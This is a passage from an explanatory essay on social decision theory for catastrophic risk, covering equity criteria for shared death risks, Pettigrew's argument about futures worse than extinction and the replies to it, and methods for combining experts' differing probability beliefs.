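With p + q fixed, the product pq is largest when the risks are equal. If a planner prefers equal risks, the last bracket must therefore be positive, which means that v is convex and the planner likes spreads in the number of deaths. For example, giving Ann and Bob independent risks of 50% is fairer than letting Ann die for certain, but it creates a 25% chance that both die.

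Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extend it to dependent risks and identify when more equity and more correlation make a situation more catastrophic. The conflict over individual risks does not arise between the certain loss and the extinction gamble, because everyone has a 1% risk under both.

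*Equity Axioms for Public Risks* (Fishburn, 1984) compares six principles for sharing a risk of death between two people and identifies which of them a planner can consistently combine. *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation* (Fishburn and Straffin, 1989) does similar work on axioms for comparing whole distributions of deaths. Such principles can conflict partly because people can care about equal chances beforehand, equal outcomes afterwards, or both.

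Equal outcomes favour the extinction gamble, since everyone shares the same fate. Fleurbaey proposes a criterion that takes this into account. For each possible outcome, it finds the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averages these levels by probability. A common formula for that level is

φ⁻¹[(φ(u₁) + … + φ(uₙ))/n],

where u₁ to uₙ are the individual utilities and φ is concave, so that inequality lowers the result. The table applies three criteria to two people who each have a 50% risk of dying, with utility 1 for living and 0 for dying. Fleurbaey's criterion uses the square root for φ.

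| Criterion | Exactly one dies | Independent risks | Both die or neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Square root of the share surviving | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Fleurbaey's criterion | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The catastrophe-averse planner and Fleurbaey's criterion rank the three situations in opposite orders, although both use a square root. The planner applies it to society's total and is averse to variation in that total across outcomes, while Fleurbaey's criterion applies it to individuals and penalises inequality within each outcome. With 8 billion people, the criterion gives the certain loss a value of 0.98 and the extinction gamble 0.99. It ranks the gamble above the certain loss as long as the extinction risk is below 1.99%.

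Fleurbaey argues that when everyone would fare equally well in every possible outcome, society is like one person taking a risk, so the planner has no reason to be more cautious than the people themselves. He thinks catastrophe avoidance appeals to us only because we worry about later generations, and replies that the population in his framework already includes them. But that population is fixed, and extinction determines whether later generations exist, so his argument is stronger for a disaster that strikes one generation than for extinction.

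Another difficulty is that the value of a risk can depend on people it does not affect. Suppose Ann can gamble while Bob's welfare stays the same. Under Fleurbaey's criterion, whether her gamble is good for society can depend on how well off Bob is, or was if he is already dead. Fleurbaey considers a planner who respects the expected utility of any group that shares a risk while everyone else faces none. If this planner also never rejects an option that is better in every state of the world, they must be a utilitarian, possibly one who weights people differently.

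*Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) asks which versions of Fleurbaey's criterion ignore the welfare of the dead. The answer is only the utilitarian sum and a special multiplicative form. Rheinberger and Treich describe a multiplicative criterion, which maximises the expected value of

(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − ε u₁) × … × (1 − ε uₙ)].

A person unaffected by the choice contributes the same factor to every product and so cannot change the ranking. Independent noise dropped out of the exponential developer's choice in the same way. If utility is 1 for living and 0 for dying, this criterion is exponential utility in the number of survivors. It is catastrophe-averse when ε is positive and catastrophe-accepting when ε is negative. With ε at one in a billion, the certain loss is only as bad as an extinction risk of about 1 in 36,000. The criterion is consistent, but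 the planner must still justify the choice of ε.

### Futures worse than extinction

Some outcomes could be worse than extinction in terms of total welfare. Pettigrew argues that a long future could contain vast misery, for example if a small oligarchy enslaved everyone else. Work to prevent extinction might then make the worst outcome more likely, and risk aversion could count against that work.

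Pettigrew compares doing nothing with giving to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works for a long, happy future but sometimes secures a long future that isn't happy. The Quiet End Foundation works for a painless end to humanity. The welfare levels and starting probabilities below are illustrative, and the changes to those probabilities follow the proportions Pettigrew assumes.

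| Future | Welfare | No donation | Happy Future Fund | Quiet End Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | 10% | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10 | 50% | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| Extinction within a century | 0 | 39% | 38.4% | 39.6% |
| Long and miserable | −100 | 1% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Mean | | 14.00 | 14.22 | 13.98 |
| Risk-weighted value, f(p) = p² | | 2.51 | 2.43 | 2.82 |

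Someone who maximises expected welfare supports the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew instead uses Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which favours the Quiet End Foundation when the weighting function is the convex f(p) = p². Second-order dominance does not rank any of the three options above another, because the Happy Future Fund has both the highest mean and the highest chance of the worst outcome, while the Quiet End Foundation has the lowest mean and the lowest chance of that outcome. If no future could be worse than extinction, the Happy Future Fund would first-order dominate the other two.

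Pettigrew also argues that a moral decision should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone it affects, giving more weight to the more cautious attitudes. His example is a lead hiker who must decide in bad weather whether a roped group should go on. Some of the other hikers would want to turn back, but the leader cannot consult them. Many people think the leader should turn back.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the example differently, arguing that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They also point out that our choices affect which people will exist and how cautious those people will be. Suppose a parent could have a child now, who would have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love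 risk. Whichever child the parent has, that child's attitude to risk implies that the parent should have had the other one. Both choices would therefore be wrong under a rule that follows the risk attitudes of future people.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply is that people can reduce the chance of a miserable future directly, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. Moving a percentage point of probability from a miserable future to a happy one is better than moving it to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. This does not prove that direct work is always more effective, since the same effort might move less probability that way. They also doubt that extinction could ever be voluntary, and warn that attempts to hasten it could make misery more likely.

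In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew says that many readers will see the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the argument's assumptions, and he stays neutral himself. For a regulator, the argument mainly implies that a catastrophe tail should include terrible futures in which humanity survives. A release that lowers the risk of extinction but raises the risk of such a future cannot second-order dominate the alternative.

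### Combining different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. When people disagree about probabilities, they can all support an option for incompatible reasons, which economists call spurious unanimity. Suppose a release will make one of two groups better off by 100 and the other worse off by 200. Each group is 80% sure that it will be the winner, so each expects to gain 40. Both groups want the release, although it is certain to lower their combined welfare by 100.

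A regulator should therefore not follow every unanimous preference. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan et al., 2016) allows each person to have a set of plausible probability models instead of one, and applies the Pareto principle only when each person's preference holds under every model in their set. According to the summary of these results in *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), limiting the principle to outcomes that everyone values in the same way is equivalent to using a weighted sum of people's utilities and choosing the planner's models from people's own models or mixtures of them. The full version gives more guidance, but it requires the planner's models to lie where some people's sets overlap, and such an overlap may not exist.

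The choice between A and B illustrates the two versions. As before, A has a 1% chance of catastrophe, and it second-order dominates B whenever B's chance is at least 2%.

| One expert's range for B | Another expert's range for B | Range including mixtures | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2–3% | 2.5–4% | 2.2–4%: A dominates | 2.5–3%: A dominates |
| 1.5–2.5% | 2.2–3% | 1.5–3%: unranked | 2.2–2.5%: A dominates |
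| 1.2–1.6% | 2.5–3% | 1.2–3%: unranked | none |

In the first row, the regulator can reject B without deciding which expert is right. In the second, the regulator must rely on the overlap, which ignores one expert's belief that B's risk could be as low as 1.5%. In the third, the experts share no model, so the regulator must choose between them or leave the paths unranked.

Mudekereza considers a utilitarian planner who also worries that everyone's models may be wrong, and gives expert disagreement about AI as an example. If this planner follows the more limited version of the Pareto principle, the planner always adopts one person's beliefs instead of combining several people's. Mudekereza calls this an impossibility result because one person dictates the planner's beliefs.

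The planner can choose any set of the available models and picks the one that gives the highest welfare. Since a cautious planner's valuation can only fall as the set of models grows, the planner settles on one model. For a single model q, the criterion becomes one that Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed,

−λ ln E_q[e^(−u/λ)],

where u is social utility and a smaller λ means more concern that the model is wrong. This is a convex function of the probabilities in q, so a mixture of two models never has a higher value than the better of the two.

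A regulator has good reason not to choose beliefs this way. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a release causes a catastrophe at 1%, another puts it at 3%, and they agree about everything else. The formula gives higher welfare at 1%, so picking the model with the highest welfare means picking the more optimistic expert.

Mudekereza shows that the planner can combine beliefs under the full version of the principle if people's tastes differ, some of them share at least one model, and each person's set consists of all models within some distance of their preferred one. When the sets overlap at a single point, the planner's belief is a weighted average of the preferred models, with more weight on people who have smaller sets. This gives confident people more influence whether or not they are accurate. An expert who was wrongly certain that B is safe would pull the average towards B, while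 one who honestly reported a wide range would have less influence.
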